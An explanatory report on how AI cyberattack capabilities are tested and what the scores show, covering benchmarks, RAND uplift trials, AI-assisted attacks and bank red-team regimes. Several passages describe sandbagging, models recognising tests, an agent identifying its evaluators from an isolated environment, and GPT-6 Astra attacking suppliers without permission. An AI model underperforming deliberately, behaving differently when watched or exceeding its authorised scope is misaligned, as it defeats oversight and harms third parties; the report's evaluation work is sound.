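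Anyone who runs a hacking test also has a duty of care to people who never agreed to take part. AISI now requires a reason for giving an agent internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run, and adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. These precautions cost money and may make a test less realistic, but reading transcripts afterwards can't prevent harm. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, made the same point in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

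### Scores that are too low

Refusals can make a capable model look weak, as in the hospital example. In the Dreadnode study, the milder rule against cheating seems to have stopped Grok 4.20 from trying. It ended 18 of its 23 attempts within six messages, and in 13 it never used a tool. It had passed five puzzles under the first set of instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues excluded all 23 attempts instead of counting them as failures.

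Errors caused by refusals are easy to detect because the transcripts are short and contain few actions. Testers can report refusals separately with almost no effort, but to learn what the model could have done, they usually need its developer to supply a version without safeguards. Faulty tools also lower scores and are easier to fix, but someone has to notice them.

Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is much harder to detect. A model might fail on purpose if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions, and the transcript may then contain only plausible mistakes. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tends to give up early on ExploitGym, which looks like poor judgement or low effort. We have no particular reason to suspect sandbagging, but a sandbagging model could produce the same transcript. In December 2025, AISI published an exercise that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging.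 Testers can also compare a model's results across many prompts and scaffolds, though a model that underperformed consistently would pass that check.

To sandbag only during tests, a model would have to recognise when it was being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment a good deal. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its own research platform to see what it could learn. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of its research.

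Recognising a test can raise a model's score as well as lower it. A model that believes a hospital network is fictional may attack it more readily than a real one, so the test would overstate how often the model would carry out such an attack for a criminal. A model that expects its testers to watch for dangerous abilities might attack less readily. Testers can make the environment more realistic and remove clues such as the organisation's name, but that takes time, and they can't be sure they have found every clue.

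## Do scores predict real attacks or real security?

Suppose the testers have dealt with all these faults, and the agent really did succeed in six of ten attempts on the invented hospital. That score alone doesn't show that criminals will use agents like this one to rob hospitals. Nor would ten failures alone show that a hospital with the same network is safe. The first claim is about harm and the second is about security, and they need different evidence.

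### From a score to an attack

A criminal who wants to repeat the hospital result needs access to the model. The agent got its six successes with safeguards off, but mostly refused with them on. The criminal could use an open-weight model, which would probably be some months behind, or go through a middleman. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen attackers rely on "illegal API resellers", who resell access to AI models.

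The criminal also has to choose a target. The testers gave their agent a hospital with a flaw in its website, but a criminal with a list of several hundred hospitals doesn't know which ones have such a flaw. Some tests remove the problem of getting in, as Zero Energy did by accident. The criminal also has to stay unnoticed, which is hardly a problem on a test range without active defenders.

A real attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out and expects to gain from it. A criminal who steals a patient record, for example, makes no money until someone buys it or the hospital pays. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient, but not to fundamentally change their goals.

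Some invented numbers show how much these obstacles matter. The criminal has a list of 300 hospitals and an open-weight model that takes over vulnerable networks in 20% of attempts, at $60 an attempt. One hospital in ten has a suitable weakness, half of the successful intrusions go unnoticed for long enough, and one victim in four pays. With one attempt per hospital, the expected number of payments is:

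300 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.75

The attempts cost $18,000 in total, so the criminal breaks even if the average payment is $24,000. The break-even payment would fall to $8,000 if the model succeeded 60% of the time, or if the model stayed the same but three in ten hospitals had the weakness. A benchmark can measure the model's success rate, but not the share of hospitals that have the weakness or the share that would pay.

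### A trial of people with AI help

Most benchmarks also leave out the person using the AI. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a US research organisation, to find out how much AI helps people who aren't expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 157 people, from novices to people with technical skills, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The participants worked through three complete attack chains. Half of them could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

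The trial generally found no statistically significant increase in chain completion with AI access. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

This result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. With about 78 people in each group and completion rates near 50%, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. If half of the participants were novices, the margin for novices alone is about 22 points, so their 18-point gain could be chance or a large real effect. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, so those can't show whether AI helps a little.

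AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, but slowly, the AI group's average time would go up even though the AI had helped.

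Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people could do with models that sometimes refused requests, so its results apply better to a novice with an ordinary subscription than to a criminal with an unfiltered model.

### The same challenges a few months later

Four weeks after the trial's results came out, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The trial's participants had eight hours, while the agent solved each challenge in under an hour. The AI charges for all the challenges totaled less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking,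 and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that were out of reach for non-experts in 2025. That is plausible, since the agent left so little for a novice to do. But the follow-up measured what an agent could do under researchers' supervision, with no novices and no control group, so it can't provide a new uplift figure to compare with the 18 points.

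It also changed two things at once. The models were newer, and they worked as agents that ran commands themselves, while the people in the trial had used chatbots and carried out the steps on their own. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code or a similar scaffold would show how much each change contributed. That would help a lot in forecasting the next jump, but it hardly matters to a hospital worried about criminals, because criminals can get both the newer models and the agent tools.

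In one run, a model found and used progress that another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that if an organisation only partly cleans up after an attack, the next agent may get in faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest. The leftover progress is also a flaw in the test, because at least one of the times or costs would presumably have been higher if the researchers had reset the target first.

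The two studies show how quickly this kind of evidence becomes outdated. The trial ended in January 2026 and found that AI gave no significant help with these attacks, but this result wasn't published until 28 May. The follow-up describes AI as it stood in April, when a publicly available agent could already carry out the attacks almost alone. RAND wasn't at fault, because recruiting 157 people, watching them work and reviewing the results takes months, and AI kept improving in the meantime.

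A finding that AI can't help people complete an attack goes out of date much faster than a finding that it can. An agent that can complete an attack chain today will still be able to in 2028 if the software in the chain hasn't changed, but a finding that people with AI can't complete it applies only to the models tested and the way they were used. Testers can update a result cheaply by running each new model on the same challenges, as RAND did for less than $20. This stops working once models solve every challenge, and Sperisen and colleagues think theirs may be close to that point. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) adds that security tests go out of date as fast as people disclose and patch the flaws in them, while most other benchmarks go out of date slowly.

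### How benchmarks compare with attackers' work

RAND's challenges at least covered complete attacks. Many benchmarks cover only the beginning of one, according to *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, by Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues at KU Leuven and the Royal Military Academy in Belgium. They sorted the contents of six benchmarks from before 2026 using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The table shows roughly what share of each benchmark deals with getting in, including studying the target, and what share deals with work that requires a foothold, including moving between machines. The rest covers tactics that can come at either stage.

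| Benchmark | Getting in | Work after entry | Of which moving between machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Pentest-Benchmark | 69% | 15% | 0% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| 3CB | 13% | 33% | 7% |
| GoAD | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AutoAttacker | 28% | 28% | 6% |
| MHBench | 17% | 42% | 11% |

Missotten and colleagues compare these shares with an estimate that attackers spend about 80% of their time moving between machines. If that estimate is right, all six give this activity far too little weight.

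The 80% figure calls for caution. It comes from a security company's 2016 white paper that is no longer online at its original address. It also measures time, while the table counts tasks, and a single task of moving through a network could take longer than ten puzzles. Google DeepMind's experts estimated costs for 13 major attacks and put more than a third of the cost into preparing exploits and malicious software. Their seven-phase model has no separate phase for moving between machines, so the two estimates don't directly contradict each other, but it remains quite unclear where attackers' effort goes.

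Missotten and colleagues at Leuven also give a more solid figure. In 2024, intruders stayed in a network for a median of 11 days before anyone noticed them, down from 205 days in 2014. The team reads this as a sign of long, laborious work after entry, but intruders may spend some of that time waiting or selling the access to somebody else. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy. An agent working at that speed in a real network could finish well within the 11-day median, unless its activity was noisy enough to be detected sooner.

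Missotten and colleagues criticized tests for leaving out work that makes up most of AISI's ranges, so their criticism fits the tests of 2025 better than the newest ones. It still applies to single-flaw benchmarks such as ExploitBench, where the attack ends as soon as the agent runs its own code.

Those narrower skills carry over to real systems. The Leuven paper notes that XBOW, a commercial AI hacking system, topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for reports of flaws in their products. XBOW did this by finding flaws, without going on to move through anyone's network.

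### What attackers have done since September 2026

Real attacks provide better evidence of harm than any benchmark, and more of that evidence emerged in the autumn of 2026. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. In incidents across several sectors, attackers used *agentic offensive frameworks*, scaffolds built for authorised security testing that let AI agents probe a target by themselves. Martin says Artex is getting the most attention. It was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

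Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that, according to the NCSC, the attacks made services unavailable or breached systems. The tools are also widespread. The security company Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines, though some may belong to legitimate testers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

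According to the NCSC, the attackers got in through default or leaked passwords, badly protected interfaces between programs, and mistakes in how organisations had set up their systems, rather than through new flaws or known ones that the victim had failed to patch. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes tools that search for systems exposed to the internet and then rapidly try lists of weak passwords. A typical attacker could already have done all of this by hand, but the AI agents did it faster and more thoroughly, at little cost. The NCSC says that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of it.

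PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* finds much the same pattern in accounts from Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, in which agents scan exposed systems, test credentials and adapt when blocked. The security company CrowdStrike says that Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days, ITPro reports. The figure doesn't show how many of those organisations the group got into.

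These attacks are very different from the tasks in ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which require an agent to turn memory errors in browsers and operating systems into working exploits. They have more in common with Booz Allen's tests, where models started with a stolen login or tried default passwords on factory equipment. They are closest to searching thousands of organisations for the few with an easy way in, which hardly any benchmark measures. A test of that would measure how many weaknesses an agent finds per dollar and how many alarms it sets off.

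The best models' scores on hard exploit tests don't explain the rise, because the tasks were easy and attackers combined the frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. The rise followed the release of free tools such as Artex and Cairn earlier in the year, which suggests that good scaffolds and low prices mattered more than raw ability.

The hard tests are still relevant. Attackers guess passwords because they use the easiest method that works. If more organisations fixed the basics, attackers would have more reason to use the skills that ExploitBench measures, and open-weight models would by then be closer to having them. The NCSC seems to expect something worse than password guessing. In November it told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack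 on critical infrastructure within two years*.

The NCSC calls the frameworks noisy and easy to detect, but field reports can only describe attacks that somebody detected. An agent that entered quietly through a new flaw might not appear in these reports, or might be attributed to a skilled human. So while the reports are good evidence that AI is making crude attacks more common, they are rather poor evidence that sophisticated AI attacks aren't happening.

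### What a failed attack shows

An operator usually cares less about how many attacks there will be than about whether its own systems would withstand one. On that question, a successful attack in a test is much stronger evidence than a failed one. If an agent takes over a copy of a hospital's network, a path through that network exists. If the agent fails, the test shows only that this agent didn't find a path with the budget and starting point it was given.

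GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy were evidence of that model's limits rather than of the network's security, since both Astra models later got through the network in every run they completed. Before those runs, Sol's failures and the NCSC's design review might together have persuaded someone that the network was secure.

Even a successful attack proves only that there is a path through the tested system, which may differ from the system in use. For example, the path may depend on a router that is misconfigured only in the test copy. The result also doesn't show how many other paths there are, so an operator who closes the one the agent found has to test again.

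How much a failure should reassure an operator depends on how likely the agent was to find a path if there was one. Let e be the chance, before the test, that a usable path exists, and s the chance that the agent would find an existing path. After a failure, the chance that a path exists is:

e(1 − s) ÷ [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)]

Suppose the hospital's security staff think there is an 80% chance that their network has a usable path.

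| Chance that the agent would find an existing path | Chance that a path exists after the agent fails |
|---|---|
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 99% | 4% |

An agent's failure to break into a system would be strong evidence that the system is secure if the agent nearly always finds an attack path when one exists, but a weak agent's failure is almost no evidence.

Testers can estimate s by giving the agent systems that they know to be vulnerable. CatastropheBench includes such a check, perhaps unintentionally. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 failed even on the program versions from 2010, which almost certainly have exploitable flaws. The agents' s was evidently low under those conditions, so their failures on the current versions are weak evidence that those versions are secure. Planting flaws in a copy of the hospital's own network would be a more direct check, but it would probably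 overestimate s. Booz Allen found that models which did almost perfectly on a planted flaw scored zero on a real one.

A larger token budget also makes a failure more informative. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on the institute's ranges by up to 59%. Using several different agents also helps, because one may find what another misses.

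A failed attack is the strongest evidence of security when the agent starts with generous access. If an agent fails even with a staff login, a map of the network and the source code of the hospital's software, it would probably also fail with less. A failure from outside doesn't show that the hospital would be safe if someone stole a staff password. But a success with that much access doesn't show that an outsider could get in. Testers should therefore copy the attacker's real position to assess the threat, and give the agent more access to assess the hospital's defences.

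Transcripts show what the agent tried. If it failed ten times but never looked at the remote access portal, those failures are no evidence about the portal's security, however much effort it put in elsewhere. Failures caused by refusals or broken tools are no evidence about the network's security either. Even a failure in a well-run test goes out of date, because the hospital will change its network and somebody will release a better agent.

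### The argument against a security meter

Combining many tests into one security score would not let an operator avoid these problems, according to Gary McGraw, a cofounder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which studies the security of AI systems. He told Fortune (2026) that current benchmarks tend to measure how well AI performs security tasks, not how secure the systems themselves are. The institute's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), the report that Schneier recommended, makes the full case. It is about AI security, but its central point, that security is a property of a whole system, applies equally to a hospital network.

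A hospital's booking website and records database could each pass every test alone, and the hospital could still lose its records because the database accepts any request from the website. Adding up their scores would not reveal this weakness. The institute also argues that benchmarks measure narrow performance and that publishing them contaminates them. It calls today's security benchmarks "Halloween costumes in a security theater" and compares AI security today to software security in 1998, when people focused on one type of memory error and on attacking finished programs.

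*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) examines AI-written code using BaxBench, a benchmark that runs one to four security tests on each program and covers 13 types of weakness. In one case, the AI received 41 security requirements and still wrote code that failed, because none of them covered the weakness being tested, a text-matching pattern that takes too long to process. Code passed when the instructions named the weaknesses in the test. An operator comparing the two programs by score would prefer the second, even though the AI had simply been told what would be tested. Code can also pass while containing other weaknesses that BaxBench doesn't test for.

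The Berryville Institute would rather look at how an organisation works. It points to the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which McGraw created with Sammy Migues and Brian Chess in 2008, so McGraw is partly recommending his own work. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) explains that under BSIMM, outside assessors record whether an organisation has adopted each of 128 security activities.

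A yes-or-no assessment of whether an organization has adopted a security activity doesn't show whether that activity reaches every machine. UnitedHealth might well have received credit in such an assessment for the multi-factor authentication policy it says it had, but that policy didn't protect the server the criminals used. The institute itself says that no approach will produce a security meter.

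Software security cannot be measured directly, but imperfect metrics can still be useful. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2021) cites the security researcher Steven Bellovin, who was among the first to argue that metrics for software security are infeasible. The paper agrees, but argues that people still need acceptable, imperfect metrics to make decisions and to judge whether a change has improved security. It also reports a serious bias in the equation behind an official ranking of the most dangerous software weaknesses. The bias made the ranking misleading, but because the ranking used an explicit equation, other people could find the error and propose a correction.

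Comparing two versions of a system requires much less than measuring how secure either one is. Suppose an agent takes over the hospital's old network in nine attempts out of ten, and a redesigned version in two out of ten under the same conditions. If the redesign had made no difference, a gap this large would turn up less than 1% of the time. The hospital still doesn't know how secure it is, but it has good reason to think the redesign helps against this agent. ExploitGym includes a real comparison of this kind. When Wang and colleagues switched standard defences back on, 112 of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits stopped working, which is a useful measure of how much those defences help. Each successful attack also comes with a transcript that shows the operator what to repair.

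Such rankings can change with the attacker. A redesign that stops an agent from guessing passwords may do nothing against one that exploits the website, in which case the hospital might have been better off spending the money on securing the website. The ranking also becomes less reliable once people design networks to score well on it. If the hospital's staff keep adjusting the network until one particular agent fails, the network may stop that agent but few other attackers.

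## How are critical operators tested, and what could AI add?

Regulators have had human testers attack banks' live systems for more than ten years. The target is a working organisation, with its own staff on duty and its own old servers, so the testers learn much that a simulated network can't show them. But the tests are slow and infrequent, and the strictest rules apply mainly to finance. AI could make the attack itself much cheaper, though it would help less with the work before and after it.

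### Authorised attacks on banks

The UK scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014. The Bank of England runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, puts the average length of a project at 9 to 12 months. A firm goes through CBEST when its regulator asks, when it volunteers, or after an incident, rather than at a fixed interval. Under the guide, the hired testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that a firm has gamed the test by leaving out weak systems or warning its security staff.

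In the European Union, banks follow a framework for security tests called TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming). The European Central Bank's (ECB) *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is meant to make these tests similar across countries while leaving each country some flexibility. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the financial firms that authorities select to run a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025). The ECB oversees the tests of the largest euro-area banks.

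An ordinary penetration test usually looks for technical flaws in one system, while a threat-led test simulates a whole attack on the organisation, including its staff and procedures.

### One EU test, step by step

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). A test begins when the authority notifies the bank. The bank sets up a small control team to manage the test and keeps the test secret from nearly everyone else. Within six months of the notification, the bank must submit a list of the critical functions the testers will attack, such as payments. Its top management must approve the list.

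An outside company then typically spends about four weeks studying who might attack this bank and how. It proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. At most one may be based on an invented future threat instead of current intelligence.

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and targets the bank's live systems. The testers study the bank, trick its staff, break into machines and move from one to another until they reach agreed objectives. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they have time to test the later stages. As with hints in a benchmark, someone who hears only that the testers reached the payment system can't tell whether they would have got there without help.

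The bank's defenders don't know about the test, because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual. If they notice the intruders, the control team has to find a way to continue the test without revealing it. The team can also suspend the test if the attack threatens to damage data or disrupt an important service.

Afterwards the testers and defenders each write a report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, they replay it together and try some of the steps the testers couldn't take the first time. They might find, for example, that an alert appeared on the third day and nobody read it. Once the authority has accepted both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a repair plan. For every weakness, the plan must give the root cause, the people responsible for the repair and the risk of doing nothing.

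The authority takes part in every phase and, at the end, issues an attestation on whether the bank carried out the test properly. Neither this test nor CBEST is pass-or-fail. After a CBEST test, UK regulators follow the firm's repairs for six to 12 months or longer.

A bank that spent four weeks on threat intelligence, ran the shortest permitted attack and used all the time allowed for the other steps would need about 60 weeks, plus the time the authority takes for approvals. The threat intelligence would be at least 30 weeks old when the repair plan arrived. AI models took about 30 weeks in 2026 to go from first completing AISI's range The Last Ones to taking over Zero Energy in every completed run.

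### What the testers find

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests of banks, insurers and other financial firms. The testers used 469 tactics successfully, or about 36 per test. These counts exclude failed tactics, so they don't show a success rate.

Most of the weaknesses were familiar. Firms had unpatched systems, weak passwords and administrator accounts with too much access. Some employees kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders. Some helpdesks did little to check who was asking for help. Monitoring was often too poorly tuned to catch an attack early, and some firms had not properly separated their software development systems from those that serve customers.

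Regulators consider these firms important to the financial system, and the firms have far more money for security than a small hospital. If they still have such weaknesses, the NCSC's view that AI attackers mostly succeed through ordinary mistakes probably applies to better-funded operators too.

### Assessments without an attack

Operators outside finance more often face an assessment in which nobody tries to break in. The NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework describes the results a well-run organisation should achieve in four areas: managing risk, protecting systems, detecting attacks and limiting their effects. An assessor compares the organisation with indicators of good practice and judges whether it has achieved each result, sometimes with "partially achieved" as a middle grade. The NCSC wants assessors to use expert judgement rather than treat the indicators as a checklist. UK regulators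 use the framework for energy and water companies, and the National Health Service adopted it in 2024 for yearly security assessments of its larger organisations.

US requirements vary by sector. In 2025 the electricity grid's CIP-010 standard required operators to assess the vulnerabilities of their more important systems every 15 months, which they could do on paper. For the systems whose failure would do the most harm, it also required an active technical assessment every three years. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to review their risks, including risks to their computers, every five years. Health care providers had to carry out a risk analysis, and in January 2025 the US health department proposed also requiring a penetration test at least once a year.

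A framework assessment is cheaper than CBEST and can cover the whole organisation, including its recovery plans, which an attack on a few selected functions may not test. It also can't crash a pump, which is a real concern at the industrial plants that testbeds imitate. But an assessor who reads a sound password policy and interviews the head of security may never learn about a spreadsheet of passwords on a shared drive, which an attacker with access to the drive would find.

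### The UK government's trial

AI might help to fill the gap between a paper assessment and a year-long test. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the UK government tried this in mid-2026. In weekly sessions over a month, teams from nine government organisations used advanced models to search public government code for vulnerabilities. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and the science ministry, and AISI helped with the sessions.

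The teams chose their own methods. One team passed each codebase through six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the one before. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. Another team ran conventional scanning tools first and gave the results to the models as leads. A third turned an earlier audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for a model.

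The participants reported 407 findings. Some were critical, including a weakness that let an outsider run code on a machine used to build and publish software for an important digital service. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The models' usage charges came to £13,000, or about £32 per finding. If an engineer needed two hours to check each of the 407 findings, the work would take 814 hours, or about 20 weeks full-time for one person. At £50 an hour, checking would cost £40,700, roughly three times the AI charges, not including repairs.

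The case study doesn't report how many findings were false, but it does say that departments already knew about some of the 407 weaknesses and had covered them with other controls. In the team with the six agents, a person checked every line and dealt with the false alarms. The centre concludes that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can check them, and that finding a weakness doesn't fix it.

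It also concludes that the choice of model matters less than how people use it. That may well be true of searching code, where AISI found that many leading models performed about equally, but it isn't true of whole attacks, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models on Zero Energy showed.

### AISI attacks its own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week exercise that was closer to a real attack. AISI's staff used several models to look for mistakes in the set-up of the institute's research platform. They worked on a staging copy, which had the same defences but no real users or data, and assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

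AISI tried three methods:

| Method | Human work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A model reviews the source code | Very little to start, the most in the end | Most reports of serious flaws, many of them exaggerated |
| An agent attacks the staging copy by itself | Engineers build the test first | Found a serious and unexpected route to other users' data |
| A security researcher steers the model and approves each action | Constant attention | Found the same mistake in the set-up |

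An experienced engineer who knew the code found that many problems in the first group were less serious than the model's output indicated, or that an attacker couldn't use them. Some were deliberate compromises by AISI. AISI doesn't give a rate of false findings here either, so neither trial shows how many hours of checking an operator should expect for each genuine weakness.

The attack route took five steps, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150. The whole exercise cost less than £1,000 in AI charges.

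The exercise also tested AISI's monitoring. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. An operator with only the basic product would have learned that its monitoring could miss this kind of activity, even if the agent had found no way through. The exercise tested AISI's equipment more than its staff, because AISI doesn't report how quickly they would have reacted to the alerts.

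### What an AI attacker would change

AI would mainly make the attack cheaper. Under the EU rules, an outside attack team normally has at least three people. If they all worked full-time for 12 weeks at $2,000 a day, the rate from the earlier hospital example, the attack would cost $360,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so weekly runs for three years would cost a bank about $26,000. The two aren't equivalent, because human testers also have to deceive employees and avoid defenders, which Zero Energy didn't require. A cheaper attack also wouldn't save much on planning, replaying the attack or making repairs.

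Lower costs would allow more frequent tests. If a weakness appears at a random time between two tests held three years apart, an average of 18 months passes before the next test could find it. With monthly tests, the average would be about two weeks. Tests every three years could have missed Change Healthcare's portal, because the criminals used it less than a year and a half after UnitedHealth acquired the company.

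Agents could also cover more of the organisation. Three scenarios against selected functions leave much of a large bank untested, while an agent could test every machine that faces the internet. It would still miss a helpdesk that doesn't verify callers' identities, unless the testers let it make phone calls. Testing banks one at a time can hide their dependence on the same supplier. The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* warns that faster discovery of flaws could have effects across the system through shared suppliers and software. The EU rules allow several firms to run a pooled test that includes a common supplier, and cheap agents might make such tests more practical.

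Frequent AI tests are better suited to checking technical barriers than to checking people. A bank can run the same agent before and after a repair, provided the developer still offers that version of the model. But defenders who see a simulated attack every Monday will come to expect it, and the results will no longer show how they behave when surprised. Occasional secret tests are still better for that.

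The main objection to using agents on live systems is the risk of damage. The European Commission says even human-led tests can cause crashes, interrupt services and lose data, and it forbids testers from attacking systems outside the agreed scope. Agents don't reliably respect such limits. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. If an agent attacked a supplier during a bank's test, the bank's permission wouldn't cover that attack.

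Operators can reduce the risk by having the agent attack a staging copy or by having a person approve each action. However, a copy may differ from the live system. Approvals slow the agent down, so the test would understate the speed of a real AI attacker. Testing can also compromise confidentiality, because an agent that runs on a developer's servers sends the developer details of the bank's weaknesses. The government trial mostly avoided this problem by using code that was already public.

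### What supervisors asked for in 2026

In a joint statement in May, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury (2026) told firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that could work about as fast as AI attacks. In July, the European Supervisory Authorities' *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026) called for quick repair of weaknesses supervisors had already found, including in a 2024 stress test. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports that the ECB asked the largest banks for action plans by 31 October. UK Finance's *Frontier AI implications financial stability* (2026) reports that the Bank of England is also preparing a consultation on how firms manage cyber risk.

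This guidance is mostly about defence, so it is less useful to a bank that wants to use an AI agent as the attacker in an official test. The EU's requirements for testers are written for people and include years of experience, references from earlier work and insurance. A newly released model can't meet them, though an experienced team could presumably use the model as a tool and remain responsible for what it does.

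The EU rules allow a scenario with an AI attacker. A bank could make it the one scenario that may be based on a future threat. But after the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks, the bank could also reasonably treat an AI attacker as a current threat and save the future scenario for a more serious one.

### Measures of readiness

The FCA's review *Frontier AI cyber resilience* (September 2026) reports that firms are finding vulnerabilities faster than they can deal with them. They run short of people to check findings, engineers to write repairs and time to test the repairs. If a bank's AI tools found 40 genuine weaknesses a week and its engineers could repair 25, the backlog would reach 780 after a year. A model that found more weaknesses would make the backlog grow faster unless it also helped with repairs.

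Patching in a hurry has its own risks. The ESRB (2026), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, warns that firms will have to patch urgently without causing failures. A hospital that installs an untested patch on its records database at midday could cause the same disruption it feared from an attacker.

A benchmark score for a model contains none of this information. An operator has to measure it separately, and each measure can mislead.

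| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | Days from learning of a weakness to confirming that the repair works | Averages often leave out weaknesses that are still open |
| Time to detect | Time from the intruder's first action until a person recognises an attack | An alert counts for little if nobody reads it |
| Coverage | Share of machines, accounts and suppliers that scans and monitoring reach | The operator can't count machines it has forgotten |
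| Containment | How far an intruder gets before staff cut off access | The result depends on where and when the attack starts |
| Recovery | Time until the service works again | Restoring one server is much easier than restoring hundreds |

If a hospital repairs three weaknesses in two, three and four days but leaves two others open for 200 days, its average for completed repairs is three days, which leaves out the two weaknesses an attacker could still use.

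### A hospital tested from outside and inside

Suppose the invented hospital has repaired its booking website and wants to know how well it would withstand an AI attacker. It builds a staging copy of its network that includes 920 of its 1,000 devices, leaving out 80 old medical machines that it can't copy. Alerts from the copy go to the hospital's usual security staff, who can't tell them from real ones and may disconnect any machine in the copy.

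The testers use one fixed version of an agent, with its safeguards off and the same token budget each time. In the first 20 attempts, the agent starts on the internet without a password. In the next 20, it starts on a ward computer with a nurse's login. The hospital then takes 34 days to build a stronger barrier between the ward computers and the records database. After that, the testers repeat the attack from the ward computer.

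| Test | Reached patient records | Stopped by staff | Stopped by technical barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From outside | 0 of 20 | 0 | 20 |
| From inside | 14 of 20 | 6 | 0 |
| From inside, after the repair | 2 of 20 | 3 | 15 |

One stolen login was usually enough to reach the hospital's records, but if the hospital had tested only from outside, it might have thought they were well protected. The Bank of England recommends insider scenarios because defences may be weaker inside a network than at its edge.

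In the first inside test, the staff stopped five of the eight attempts made during office hours, but only one of the 12 made at night or at weekends. Hiring someone for the night shift might therefore help more than buying another alerting product.

The hospital could now make some statements to its regulator, but others would go beyond its evidence.

| Statement | Do the results justify it? |
|---|---|
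| "Before the repair, an intruder with a nurse's login could reach patient records." | Yes, for the staging copy. The live network is very likely to have the same weakness if the copy is accurate. |
| "Outsiders can't break in." | No. Twenty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17% for this agent, and it never tried to trick the staff. |
| "The repair makes this attack much harder." | Yes, against this agent. Successes fell from 14 to two, and the new barrier stopped 15 attempts. |
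| "We would notice an intruder." | Only sometimes, and rarely outside office hours. |
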